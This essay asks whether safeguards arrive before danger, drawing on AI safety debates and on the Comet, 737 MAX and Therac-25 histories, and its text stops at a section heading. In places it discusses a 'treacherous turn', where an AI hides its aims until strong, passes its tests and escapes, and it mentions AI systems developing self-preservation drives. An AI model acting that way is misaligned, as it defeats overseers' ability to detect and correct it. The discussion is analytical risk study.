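# Why software engineers expect safeguards to arrive before danger, and whether they do

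## What the expectation is and why engineers hold it

Many software engineers assume that by the time a technology becomes dangerous, its builders will have added safeguards, meaning measures that prevent or limit harm. Examples include an interlock that stops a machine when someone opens its cover, a filter on a program's output, an isolated environment for tests and a rule that stops a release. These engineers assume this about technology in general, and lately they apply it above all to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If they are right, most warnings about future models describe products that no company will ship in that state, but if they are wrong, somebody has to start the safety work well before it would begin in ordinary development.

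Grady Booch, IBM's chief scientist for software engineering and a co-creator of the Unified Modeling Language (a notation for drawing software designs), gave a popular version of the view in the TED talk *Don't fear superintelligent AI* (Booch, 2017). He described designing an AI to help run a crewed flight to Mars. It would be like HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001*, but would not turn on its crew. Booch called this a hard engineering problem that he thought engineers could solve. He argued that training a hostile system of that kind would be far beyond a lone attacker's means, and that "we'll certainly see them coming". As for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, he said "we can always unplug them".

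John Carmack, who programmed the games *Doom* and *Quake*, founded a start-up to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any intellectual task a person can. Carmack called work on AI safety "premature" in the 2022 *John Carmack* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Carmack reasoned that the first human-level system would need thousands of specialised chips and that data centres take years to build, so no system would advance suddenly and people would have time to debate safety once they knew what the system was like. Safety work should begin, in Carmack's view, when a system has roughly the mind of a toddler. At that point, Carmack told Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* in 2023, "you can deploy an army of engineers", psychologists and scientists to study it. Carmack acknowledged on the podcast that society reaches agreement slowly and that this might be a reason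 to start sooner. Carmack said "Maybe that's true", but would not put money into it.

### Three versions and four dates

The expectation contains three claims: somebody will invent the safeguards in time, the people who build and run the technology will install them in time, and the installed safeguards will work. A person can hold one of these claims without the others. Carmack's army of engineers is a prediction about invention, and it does not cover who will add the safeguards to products, or when. Booch's joke about the plug assumes that an off switch exists, that someone can reach it, and that it works.

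A safeguard can be installed decades after it is invented. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file so that a computer can check whether anyone has altered it. He writes that specialists knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996 and practical attacks emerged in 2004, yet many systems still used it as late as 2020. Better methods were available long before then, so an engineer who says "we solved that" about MD5 is right that a fix had been invented but wrong by many years about when systems adopted it.

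Claims about whether safeguards arrive before danger can be checked for any technology using four dates: when people recognised the hazard, when a safeguard first existed, when it came into general use, and when the first serious harm occurred. A safeguard leads if it is in general use before the first serious harm, and lags if it comes into general use afterwards.

Suppose a firm makes robot lawnmowers. In 2010 one of its engineers notices that the blade keeps turning when somebody lifts the machine. In 2011 a colleague designs a sensor that stops the motor when the mower is lifted. In 2013 a mower badly injures a child who picked it up, and by 2015 most mowers on sale have the sensor. The firm's engineers knew about the hazard and had designed a safeguard two years before the injury, but general use of the sensor lagged the injury by two years. The claim that safeguards work needs separate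 evidence about what happened after installation, because these dates would be the same even if the sensor jammed in wet grass.

The date a hazard was recognized can depend on whose knowledge is counted. A specialist may describe it in print years before the people who build the product hear of it, so the builders can truthfully say "we didn't know" even though someone in their field had already described the hazard.

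### The argument and its premises

Engineers seldom spell out why safeguards should lead. Put as an argument, the reasoning seems to need four premises:

1. Problems show themselves early, while they are still small.
2. Nobody wants to build an unsafe product.
3. An unsafe product does not sell.
4. There is time to fix what people find.

If all four hold, safeguards should usually arrive before serious harm, and no one needs to plan specially for it.

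The most careful statement of this reasoning for AI comes from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. In early 2020 he summarised in the *Alignment Newsletter* four conversations that the research group AI Impacts had held with people who expected AI safety to be solved more or less by default. The four were Shah himself, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Adam Gleave, and the economist Robin Hanson. Shah's main reason for optimism was that "we will see problems in advance, and we will solve them". He thought developers had every motive to solve them, since none of them wants an unaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its designers did not intend. All four thought sudden leaps in AI were unlikely. In Shah's reading, they also agreed that people will be better placed to solve the problem when they know more about it and have powerful systems to study, and that the ordinary machine-learning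 community will try to fix problems as the evidence comes in.

Much depends on whether problems do appear early. Shah later wrote that most of his optimism came from believing that warning signs will come and that the field will not ignore them. The classic objection is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad aims behaves well until it is strong enough to pursue them. Its developers would then learn nothing from early tests, or would be misled by them. Christiano took the objection seriously but thought the chain of events leading to disaster could break in many places. He put the expected loss from AI at roughly 10% of the future's value. One thing that would change his mind was seeing a real system make a treacherous turn on a small, survivable scale. That is a reasonable test, though it also assumes that the first such turn will be small.

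Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives examples of foresight failing in both directions. AI companions surprised most observers, as did the harm that chatbots do when they flatter and agree with vulnerable users. The manipulation of elections by AI, which many people had thought imminent, had not materialised. The harms from flattery did come to light, but among users, after release. The expectation needs problems to come to light before anyone is badly hurt, and this case better fits a looser premise, that they come to light before they are enormous.

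The claim that nobody wants an unsafe product is probably the least disputed of the four, at least as a description of motives. Shah extended it to competition between developers, which worried him less than it worried most of his colleagues. But wanting safety does not determine what a builder will accept as safe, and Shah named this as a likely crux of his disagreement with pessimists. He expected the field to solve the problems it found, while pessimists expected superficial fixes that would fail on stronger systems. He did not know why their intuitions differed. One reader replied that people in machine learning have a strong habit of applying fixes until something looks as if it works. According to Shah, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that is much more pessimistic about AI, believes that trial and error will yield only solutions that appear to work. The institute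 can therefore accept that developers will invent and install many safeguards and still expect disaster.

Gleave added that machine-learning researchers were not working on these safety problems at the time because the work seemed premature, and expected them to solve the problems eventually. Gleave would have worried less if they had begun unprompted. Hanson went further and thought a hundred or so people were enough for now, since effort achieves more once there is a concrete design to work on. Under both positions, the safeguard waits until the hazard is definite. That is an efficient use of effort only if the interval between a definite hazard and a serious harm is long.

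Even people who reject the expectation give the market premise some support. Barak treats safety as one more capability of an AI system and sees some truth in the idea that it will "take care of itself", because as models take on more serious work, customers will need them to be reliable and will pay for it. But buyers have much less reason to punish a product for harm to third parties, or for a small chance of a very large accident, than for faults that they themselves suffer. Gros, Devanbu and Yu (2023), in *AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers*, grant that market forces encourage some precautions, but judge that these "likely are not enough" to bring adequate investment against catastrophe. Their examples of misaligned AI include the algorithms that social media companies tuned for clicks and viewing time at society's expense, and those companies' products sold extremely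 well.

The remaining premise is that there will be enough time, and Shah attached a condition to it that people who repeat the argument tend to drop. He thought gradual progress much more likely than a sudden jump in capability, and wrote that several of his reasons for optimism, including the one about seeing problems in advance, are "quite weak" if the jump comes. He gave about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something comparably final) even without extra effort from people who work on long-term risks. He had put the chance of doom at 70% if there were a sudden jump, with far more uncertainty than in his other estimates. Taken at face value, the two figures imply at most about a one in seven chance of a sudden jump, since a seventh of 70% accounts for the whole remaining 10%. His optimism therefore depends largely on his judgement about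 how fast and how smoothly progress will happen.

Gradual progress can also be fast. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, trouble with one gives warning about the next, but the warning may be short. Hanson expected incremental progress and timelines on the order of centuries. Barak, writing in January 2025, also expected continuous improvement, but thought technical capability would reach the level of AGI within two to four years. A fix that takes five years to design and install would be ready early on Hanson's timeline but too late on Barak's.

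The same point applies to Carmack's plan to begin when AI reaches the toddler stage. Barak expects no distinct "AGI moment", because frontier systems' abilities are very uneven, ranging from middle-school to graduate level depending on the subject, and people may recognise the milestone only in retrospect. An engineer who waits for a recognisable toddler may still be waiting after companies have put the technology everywhere.

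### Slow adoption and slow institutions

The strongest support for the premise of time comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). The paper classes AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies. It separates the invention of a method, the building of applications on it, and their adoption by people and organisations, each of which has its own timescale. Adoption is slow in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, partly for safety reasons. According to the summary of the evidence in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, safety constraints, regulators and the complexity of real settings all limit rapid deployment, and many applied systems still run on decades-old statistical tools.

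This argument is an attractive basis for the expectation because it requires no foresight and little goodwill. If a hospital or power grid operator will not adopt an AI system until someone has shown it to be safe enough, the demand for safety limits how fast the danger can spread. Safeguards then arrive with the hazard because customers require them.

One of the essay's own examples is poor evidence that caution comes first. Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, sold a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's poor performance was discovered only after hospitals had adopted it, though the discovery does give the next hospital a good reason to be slow.

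The essay was popular with programmers. O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, praised it as a way through the hype about AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that the essay stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, makes the more useful point that the case against preparing for superintelligence does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

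In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan described a larger exception in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they publish under the essay's title. They separated two arguments that readers had treated as one. Their forecast about jobs rests on slow adoption, but their view of misuse rests on the balance between attack and defence, because "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process" by which an organisation adopts a tool. Against misuse they recommend resilience, meaning defences spread across society. On their account, these safeguards do not follow from the normal course of development. Somebody has to pay for them, and they complain that governments have been reluctant to do so.

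Earlier in 2025, Barak had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. Barak argued that nobody can count on existing institutions to make AI safe by default. Markets and other human systems take time to adapt, and so does technical safety work, while AI improves quickly and AI systems communicate and decide at machine speed. Barak compared AI with commercial aviation, where everyone involved has every reason to want safety, yet deaths per distance flown took fifty years to fall by roughly a factor of a hundred. AI may go from the equivalent of a bicycle to a spaceship in ten years. It also lacks a single measure of success such as "landed safely", because a general system can go wrong in as many ways as people can use it.

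Both sides agree that institutions are slow. They disagree about whether AI can hurt anyone before institutions adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument for dangers that depend on adoption, such as those from an AI that would run a hospital ward, because slow adoption protects people. When a danger doesn't depend on adoption, slow institutions hold back defenders but not attackers. Misuse is a danger of this kind by Kapoor and Narayanan's own account. A model that does harm inside the company training it would be another, since no outside customer has to adopt it first.

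Barak adds a practical reason to start early. Barak points out that better tools for finding software faults would achieve little if computers couldn't receive digitally signed updates over the network. People built that update system before they had any particular patch to send. An AI that can do safety research will likewise depend on monitoring, data and tests that people have already put in place, so Barak wants developers to devote a fixed, sufficiently high share of computing power to safety throughout, rather than leaving it to the end.

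### Why the premises feel true to engineers

Software engineers find and fix problems every day before those problems do much harm. A team that changes a large web service usually releases the new version gradually. It may send the change to one user in a hundred, watch the error rate, and widen the release in steps as long as the rate stays steady. If the rate rises, an engineer restores the previous version, often within minutes. When users or monitoring programs report a bug that got through, an engineer writes a patch and adds an automatic test that will detect the bug if it returns.

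The general name for this is learning from failure, which means improving a system by releasing it, observing what goes wrong and fixing it. An engineer who works this way sees problems early, and staged releases keep them small. Rollback gives the engineer time to fix them. Bug reports and patches show the engineer that colleagues want the product to work and will fix it when it does not. Twenty years of this would probably shape what a person expects from the next technology.

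Even so, the link between these habits and beliefs about AI is an inference. No study appears to have measured whether engineers who release in stages, or who have spent longer on call for a live service, expect safeguards to come sooner. The closest work is a contrast between two ways of thinking about AI risk, which the survey researcher Severin Field takes from Steinhardt. Engineers start from existing systems and from problems that are already serious, or are minor but likely to grow. Philosophers start from the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to consider thought experiments that seem implausible given today's systems. The contrast doesn't explain where these ways of thinking come from.

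The habits also rely on conditions that engineers can easily stop noticing. Someone who can report the failure has to be able to see it, the first few failures have to do little damage, and the change has to be reversible. A rollback restores the old program, but it can't undo the theft of data or recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, once other people have copies. A patch protects only the computers whose owners install it, as the long retirement of MD5 illustrates.

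Gros and colleagues, who study software engineering, describe another hidden support. Tests have gaps, and the skill and care of the people who wrote the code hopefully cover them. Version control, which records every change to a program, lets a team trace each line to a human author. Both supports weaken as machines write more of the code, and engineers will need new ways to record which tool produced a line and how someone checked it. Their existing habits may no longer be sufficient, even if they follow them as well as ever.

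### Engineers who disagree

Some software engineers disagree with this expectation, but their field has published little research on long-term AI safety. Gros and colleagues searched for papers citing any of 44 foundational works on the subject and found 4 among 7,744 papers at four leading software engineering conferences. Four leading machine-learning conferences had 225 among 24,731, a rate nearly eighteen times as high but still below 1%. The count runs only to March 2023 and misses work on reliability or robustness that serves safety without citing those 44 works. Lack of interest in AI itself doesn't explain the low count, since the researchers estimate that a third of papers at the software engineering conferences mentioned AI in the title or abstract in 2022, up from 4% ten years earlier. The figures may reflect the expectation, with engineers leaving safety until it becomes pressing,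 but they are equally consistent with engineers simply being unfamiliar with the safety literature.

People who build frontier AI have also publicly rejected these premises. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* collects several of their statements. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told the US Congress in 2018 that AGI could change the world so rapidly that people end up somewhere undesirable "before we have a chance to realize where we're even heading". He was rejecting the assumptions that the warning will come early and that there will be time to use it. DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, told *Time* in January 2023 that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things", rejecting learning from failure as a method for this technology.

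In the same collection, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, expects mistakes like those of the early jetliners that lost wings and the early cars that had no seat belts, but sees no high risk of accidentally building something that threatens humanity's existence. Although LeCun is an optimist, the safeguards in both of his comparisons came after the danger. He expects that people can survive the mistakes and learn from them, which is a more modest forecast than that safeguards will be there in time. Optimists about technology often treat the two forecasts as the same. AI Impacts warns that its quotations are a selection and may lack context, so they show that some builders hold such views but give little indication of how common those views are.

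### What surveys have measured

The closest thing to a measurement of these beliefs is a survey of AI specialists, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field invited 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers.

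Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read one of four short texts about AI, and rated the statements again. Field had drawn the statements from earlier interviews with AI researchers, using a language model to pull out the main objections to safety concerns. None of the four texts changed the ratings much.

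The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Booch's talk, which describes a simple brain that gives an illusion of intelligence and can be unplugged, would fit well in the first cluster.

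The average scores by occupation are less tidy:

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |
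| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |

Respondents from industry leaned towards seeing AI as a tool and the risks as overstated. They leaned slightly against the idea that an off switch will always be available, so the ability to shut AI down does not seem to be what reassures them. They were also the group least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. Someone who expects builders to finish the safety work before it is urgently needed might give these answers, but so might someone who has never thought about catastrophe, and Field asked no questions that would distinguish the two.

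The industry figures come from very few people, probably fourteen. Every mean in that column is consistent with that number (3.50 is 49 divided by 14, 3.57 is 50 divided by 14), and so is the 16% if about 86 people stated their occupation. If their answers varied as much as those of the whole sample, each mean has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points. The gaps between industry and academics are smaller than that, but both groups differ from the safety researchers by at least that much on whether the risks are overstated.

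Respondents who knew the safety literature tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard of it. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. The cause could as easily run the other way, with people who already worry about AI choosing to read about it. The tenth of invitees who responded also may not resemble the rest.

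The main limitation of Field's survey as evidence for this expectation is that it studied a different question. None of its nine statements concerned the timing of safeguards. The respondents were AI specialists, most of them academics, and even the industry group mixed engineers with researchers. Machine-learning researchers who doubt the case for AI risk do sometimes tell interviewers that normal development will solve the problem or that tests will catch it before release, which is almost exactly this expectation. But no published survey seems to have asked working software engineers whether they expect safeguards to exist, to be in general use, or to work by the time a technology can do serious harm. The claim that many engineers hold the expectation is therefore an impression, based on public statements like those of Booch and Carmack and on the habits of the trade.

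## Jet airliners, 1952 to today

Yann LeCun has said that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, before anyone had built a turbojet. He expects AI to become safe through repeated refinement, as cars and aeroplanes did. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he mocked the idea that engineers would put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. He said airliners became very safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". The magazine's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

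The choice of 1920 depends on how close today's AI is to superintelligence. In 2023, LeCun told TIME that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are an "off-ramp" from the road to human-level intelligence and that nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system. If he is right, engineers have nothing yet to make safe. But language models have become far more capable since 2023. Someone who expects them to develop into superhuman systems would pick a later year, perhaps 1949, when the first jet airliner was making test flights.

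### The Comet

That airliner was the de Havilland Comet, which its British manufacturer began designing in September 1946. On 2 May 1952, the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) started the world's first jet passenger service with it. Jet engines were economical only at great height, so the Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. The air pressure in its cabin exceeded the pressure outside by about 8¼ pounds per square inch, about 50% more than usual. Every flight pressurized the cabin and then released the pressure. Repeated often enough, this can cause fatigue, in which metal cracks under a load that it would easily bear once.

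The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records that de Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure, although the rules required it to withstand only one and a third times that pressure without permanent deformation. Both the company and the Air Registration Board, which set the requirements, believed that a cabin that passed this test would not fail from fatigue in service. Designers already knew that gusts could wear out wings, but until about the middle of 1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers, they had not realised that pressure cabins might need similar precautions.

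In 1953, as regulators drafted new fatigue rules, de Havilland pressurised its test section another 16,000 times, on top of 2,000 earlier cycles, before the metal split at the corner of a window. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, so the margin seemed ample.

The margin did not exist. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that de Havilland had run the fatigue test on the same section that it had earlier pumped up to double pressure. The overload had changed the metal at the corners of the Comet's squarish windows, where stress concentrated. This cold-working made the metal more resistant to fatigue than the same metal on any Comet carrying passengers. The court's technical advisers also noted that the section lacked some of the windows of a complete cabin, and that a stiff bulkhead near the important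 ones might have altered the stresses around them.

On 2 May 1953 a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian inquiry blamed the storm or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in it. On 10 January 1954 another Comet, which had made 1,290 pressurised flights, broke up in good weather near Elba, killing 35. BOAC suspended its Comet services at once. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Registration Board judged fire the most likely cause and ordered many modifications. None addressed fatigue in the cabin, because De Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 test cycles had removed any doubt about its resistance to fatigue. The Board's chairman assured the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested", and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet, which had made only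 900 pressurised flights, broke up near Naples, killing 21. The minister then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

Sir Arnold Hall, who directed the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided to test a complete cabin. His engineers put one in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin and out again to imitate the pressure of each flight. They also bent the wings to imitate gusts. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a failure would be mild enough for them to find where it began. Air would have burst the cabin with the force of a 500-pound bomb. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and the cabin split at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 1,830 more. Discolouration from algae in the water showed that the crack had been there for several pressurisations before it suddenly spread. The investigators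 put the stress on the window's edge at over 40,000 pounds per square inch, whereas de Havilland had calculated an average of 28,000 for the area around the corner.

The tank test showed that fatigue was possible, but the wreckage gave stronger evidence that it had happened. The navy and other searchers recovered about 70% of the Elba aircraft with the help of underwater television. To check how the pieces had fallen, engineers launched wooden models that broke apart in the air, and they widened the search. An Italian fishing boat then brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue beside a window. The court accepted fatigue as the cause at Elba. According to Hansard (1955), the record of Parliament, the minister explained that the court could give no definite answer about Naples, where salvage was impossible.

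Hall told the inquiry that the Comet needed only a thicker skin and some strengthening of the fuselage and wings, according to a newspaper report of November 1954, *“Slight” Changes Needed*. The Comet returned to airline service after four years, as the Comet 4. From July 1956, British rules required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. Boeing and other manufacturers of the period designed their jets to be "fail-safe", so that if one part cracked, others would carry its load and the structure would stop or divert the crack.

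The court held that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice. The company wanted a safe aircraft and spent heavily on testing, yet the fault became clear only after aircraft had broken up. This counts against the premise that careful engineers will see problems early, while they are still small.

### How far accident rates fell

Boeing has published accident figures for large Western-built commercial jets every year since 1969. The figures begin with 1959, so they leave out the first Comets. By April 1954, Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours. At about three hours per flight, that is roughly 8,300 flights, three of which ended in fatal break-ups.

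| Period | Fatal accidents per million flights | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 1952 to April 1954 | about 360 | estimate for the Comet, as above |
| 1959 | over 35 | Boeing's series, as read by Werfelman |
| 1969 | under 5 | Boeing's series, as read by Werfelman |
| 2025 | 0.09 | three fatal accidents in 33.1 million departures (Boeing) |

The rate fell nearly four hundredfold between 1959 and 2025. The figures for 1959 and 1969 come from Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, and those for 2025 from Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). The 2025 figure excludes the Air India crash that killed 260 people that June, because its cause was still undetermined when Boeing published the summary. Including it would raise the rate to 0.12.

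Other series, which include turboprops, give similar results. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the United Nations aviation agency (ICAO), puts the 2025 rate at 0.11 fatal accidents per million flights, down from 0.27 in 2024, although deaths rose from 296 to 387. The rate varies a lot from year to year because fatal accidents are so rare. The airlines' association, IATA (2026), reports an average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, or about 0.18 per million.

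Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) shows how refinement made jets safer from one generation to the next. Jets introduced from 1980 had navigation displays, along with systems that warn pilots of terrain ahead. Their rate of fatal crashes into terrain was 87% lower than the previous generation's. In the next generation, introduced from 1988, computers kept aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude, and fatal losses of control fell by 91%. Airbus has an interest in this comparison because it makes most of the newest jets. Training and regulation also improved over the same years, so the aircraft probably don't account for all of the improvement.

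LeCun is right about the outcome, but many people died before it was achieved, as the editors' note points out. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents between 1959 and 2025, which killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 outside the aircraft.

### The 737 MAX

Even this system could fail under commercial pressure. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manual.

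Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. In September 2020 investigators for a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that pressure over costs and schedule had undermined safety. They also criticised the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the fleet was grounded only after another crash, as the Comet had been.

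The fix for the MAX compared two sensors, a safeguard that was ordinary engineering long before 2018 but that the manufacturer hadn't installed. In Boeing's figures, the MAX has had 0.27 fatal hull losses (aircraft destroyed with loss of life) per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the previous generation of 737. Even the MAX's rate is less than a hundredth of the 1959 accident rate, so the failure was serious but didn't undo the industry's progress.

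### Why refinement worked

Aviation could learn from crashes partly because the harm from each one was limited and investigators could study what was left. The three Comet break-ups killed 99 people, and the deaths from that fault stopped when the minister grounded the fleet. Without the piece of roof recovered from the sea off Elba, the court would have had to rely much more on one failure in a tank test. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports airlines' concern that late accident investigations are holding back improvements.

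The investigators also had authority and were independent of the manufacturer. Hall's laboratory belonged to the government, the court took evidence in public, and the minister could withdraw a certificate. Oversight before the crashes was less independent. Four of the Air Registration Board's eighteen members represented aircraft constructors and four represented operators, and the Board shared de Havilland's mistaken belief about fatigue.

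Finally, engineers could apply what they had learned about the Comet's cabin to the later Boeing 707, because it was also a pressurised metal tube with windows. The FAA says the whole industry learned from the Comet how pressurised fuselages fatigue.

### Whether the method transfers to AI

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks AI developers should borrow from fields like aviation. He counts himself among the people who worry about AI causing extinction, but in 2021 he called their "wholesale rejection of safety best practices from other fields" one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise smart people had made. A year later he said the most important step was to write a specification, hundreds of pages long, setting out how an AI should behave in each area of use and what errors are tolerable.

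The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. He had worked at an engineering firm alongside people building missile guidance systems and part of a solar probe. These colleagues knew exactly what a component had to do and in what conditions. They modeled its performance and checked the model against measurements from many tests, ending with realistic full-scale tests where possible. Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company. In 1994 no one, including Jeff Bezos, could have specified how to run Amazon's later cloud-computing business. Developers also cannot safely rehearse the moment when AI systems first have a real chance to take power permanently.

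Byrnes still wants AI companies to follow these practices, which he considers the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time, but he doubts that the companies have the ability, culture or time to do so. He and Achiam agree that AI needs this kind of rigour but disagree about whether a long specification would help provide it.

One reader who broadly agreed with Byrnes said his view may seem counterintuitive because AI companies already write long specifications for their current models and extend them as the models improve. Another reader was less persuaded and suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, as vehicle engineers do. Byrnes answered that this was like testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain.

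The Comet supports his point about testing. De Havilland had a clear specification and ran thousands of test cycles, but the results badly misled the company because the test section differed from the real cabin in ways that seemed minor. But aviation did not have to get its first jet airliner right, and didn't, because the failures endangered only the people on board and those beneath. The argument for refinement in AI holds only if the first serious failures are similarly limited in whom they can kill.

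Gradual progress might ensure that safeguards arrive before danger, if each system is only slightly more dangerous than the one before. Byrnes rejects this with an analogy. If people fear that a large nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing steadily larger bombs doesn't help, because the first test to reveal the danger would also ignite the atmosphere. How well the analogy applies to AI depends on whether dangerous behaviour gives warning. In the tank test, the crack had lasted through several pressurisations before the cabin burst, and an inspector who knew where to look could have found it. Small steps help a great deal if misaligned systems show similar warning signs while they are weak, but a system that hides its aims until it is strong would show none.

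LeCun's wider argument from history has another weakness. In a public debate in 2023 he listed fears about writing, the printing press and trains that had turned out to be wrong or absurd. Critics replied that this is survivorship bias, because a list of wrongly feared technologies can only include ones that turned out to be safe. It leaves out passenger airships and the pesticides that did severe damage. Adding AI to the list assumes that AI will turn out to be safe too, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

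The best answer is that LeCun's case for jets doesn't depend on such a list. Jets were dangerous, and engineers made them safer by a process that anyone can examine. Airships fit the same account, since people saw the accidents and stopped using them for mass transport. This answer works as long as society survives the failures and can abandon the technology, and the history of jets and airships can't establish that for AI.

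Michael Dickens makes this point with the steam engine, which some AI safety researchers use as shorthand for a world in which aligning AI is fairly easy. Dickens argues that people could die even in that world. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which he is said to have driven into a wall. In seventy years of work on pumps, nobody had a reason to think about brakes. Dickens asks the reader to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing that any mistake would be fatal. He argues that alignment methods that worked on one AI might similarly fail on a much stronger successor, which could pass its tests and escape before anyone could adjust it. A company might also skip the necessary work for fear of being overtaken.

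The thought experiment assumes that a mistake is fatal, but Cugnot's wasn't. A defender of refinement can reply that methods may carry over from one AI to the next if the two are close enough in design and ability, as lessons from the Comet carried over to the 707. Dickens concedes that humanity would probably be all right if alignment were easy and its methods carried over, though even then he would put the chance of extinction at about 10%. He thinks the methods are unlikely to carry over to a system that can outthink its makers. The histories of the steam engine and the jet can't settle that question, because pumps and airliners can't change their behavior to pass an inspection.

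### The four dates

For fatigue in pressure cabins, the dates are fairly clear:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Engineers recognised the hazard | about mid-1952 |
| A safeguard existed | June 1954, when a fatigue test on a complete cabin began at Farnborough |
| The safeguard was in general use | July 1956, when British rules required such tests |
| First serious harm | 10 January 1954, near Elba |

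The safeguard came about two and a half years after the danger. It could be dated earlier, because engineers had proposed repeated-pressure tests for cabins by October 1952, but de Havilland's 1953 test shows that such a test could give false reassurance. No inquiry has found that fatigue also contributed to the Calcutta crash, but if it did, the lag was more than three years.

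## The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985–1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Its makers knew how such a machine could injure a patient, whereas De Havilland put the Comet into service before anyone knew that pressure cabins could fail from fatigue. Their previous model had hardware that prevented such injuries, but they left much of it out of the Therac-25. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects.

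In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), the software-safety researchers Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and US and Canadian government records. They could not obtain the manufacturer's records of how it developed the software, so they had to infer much of that history.

### Two beams and a turntable

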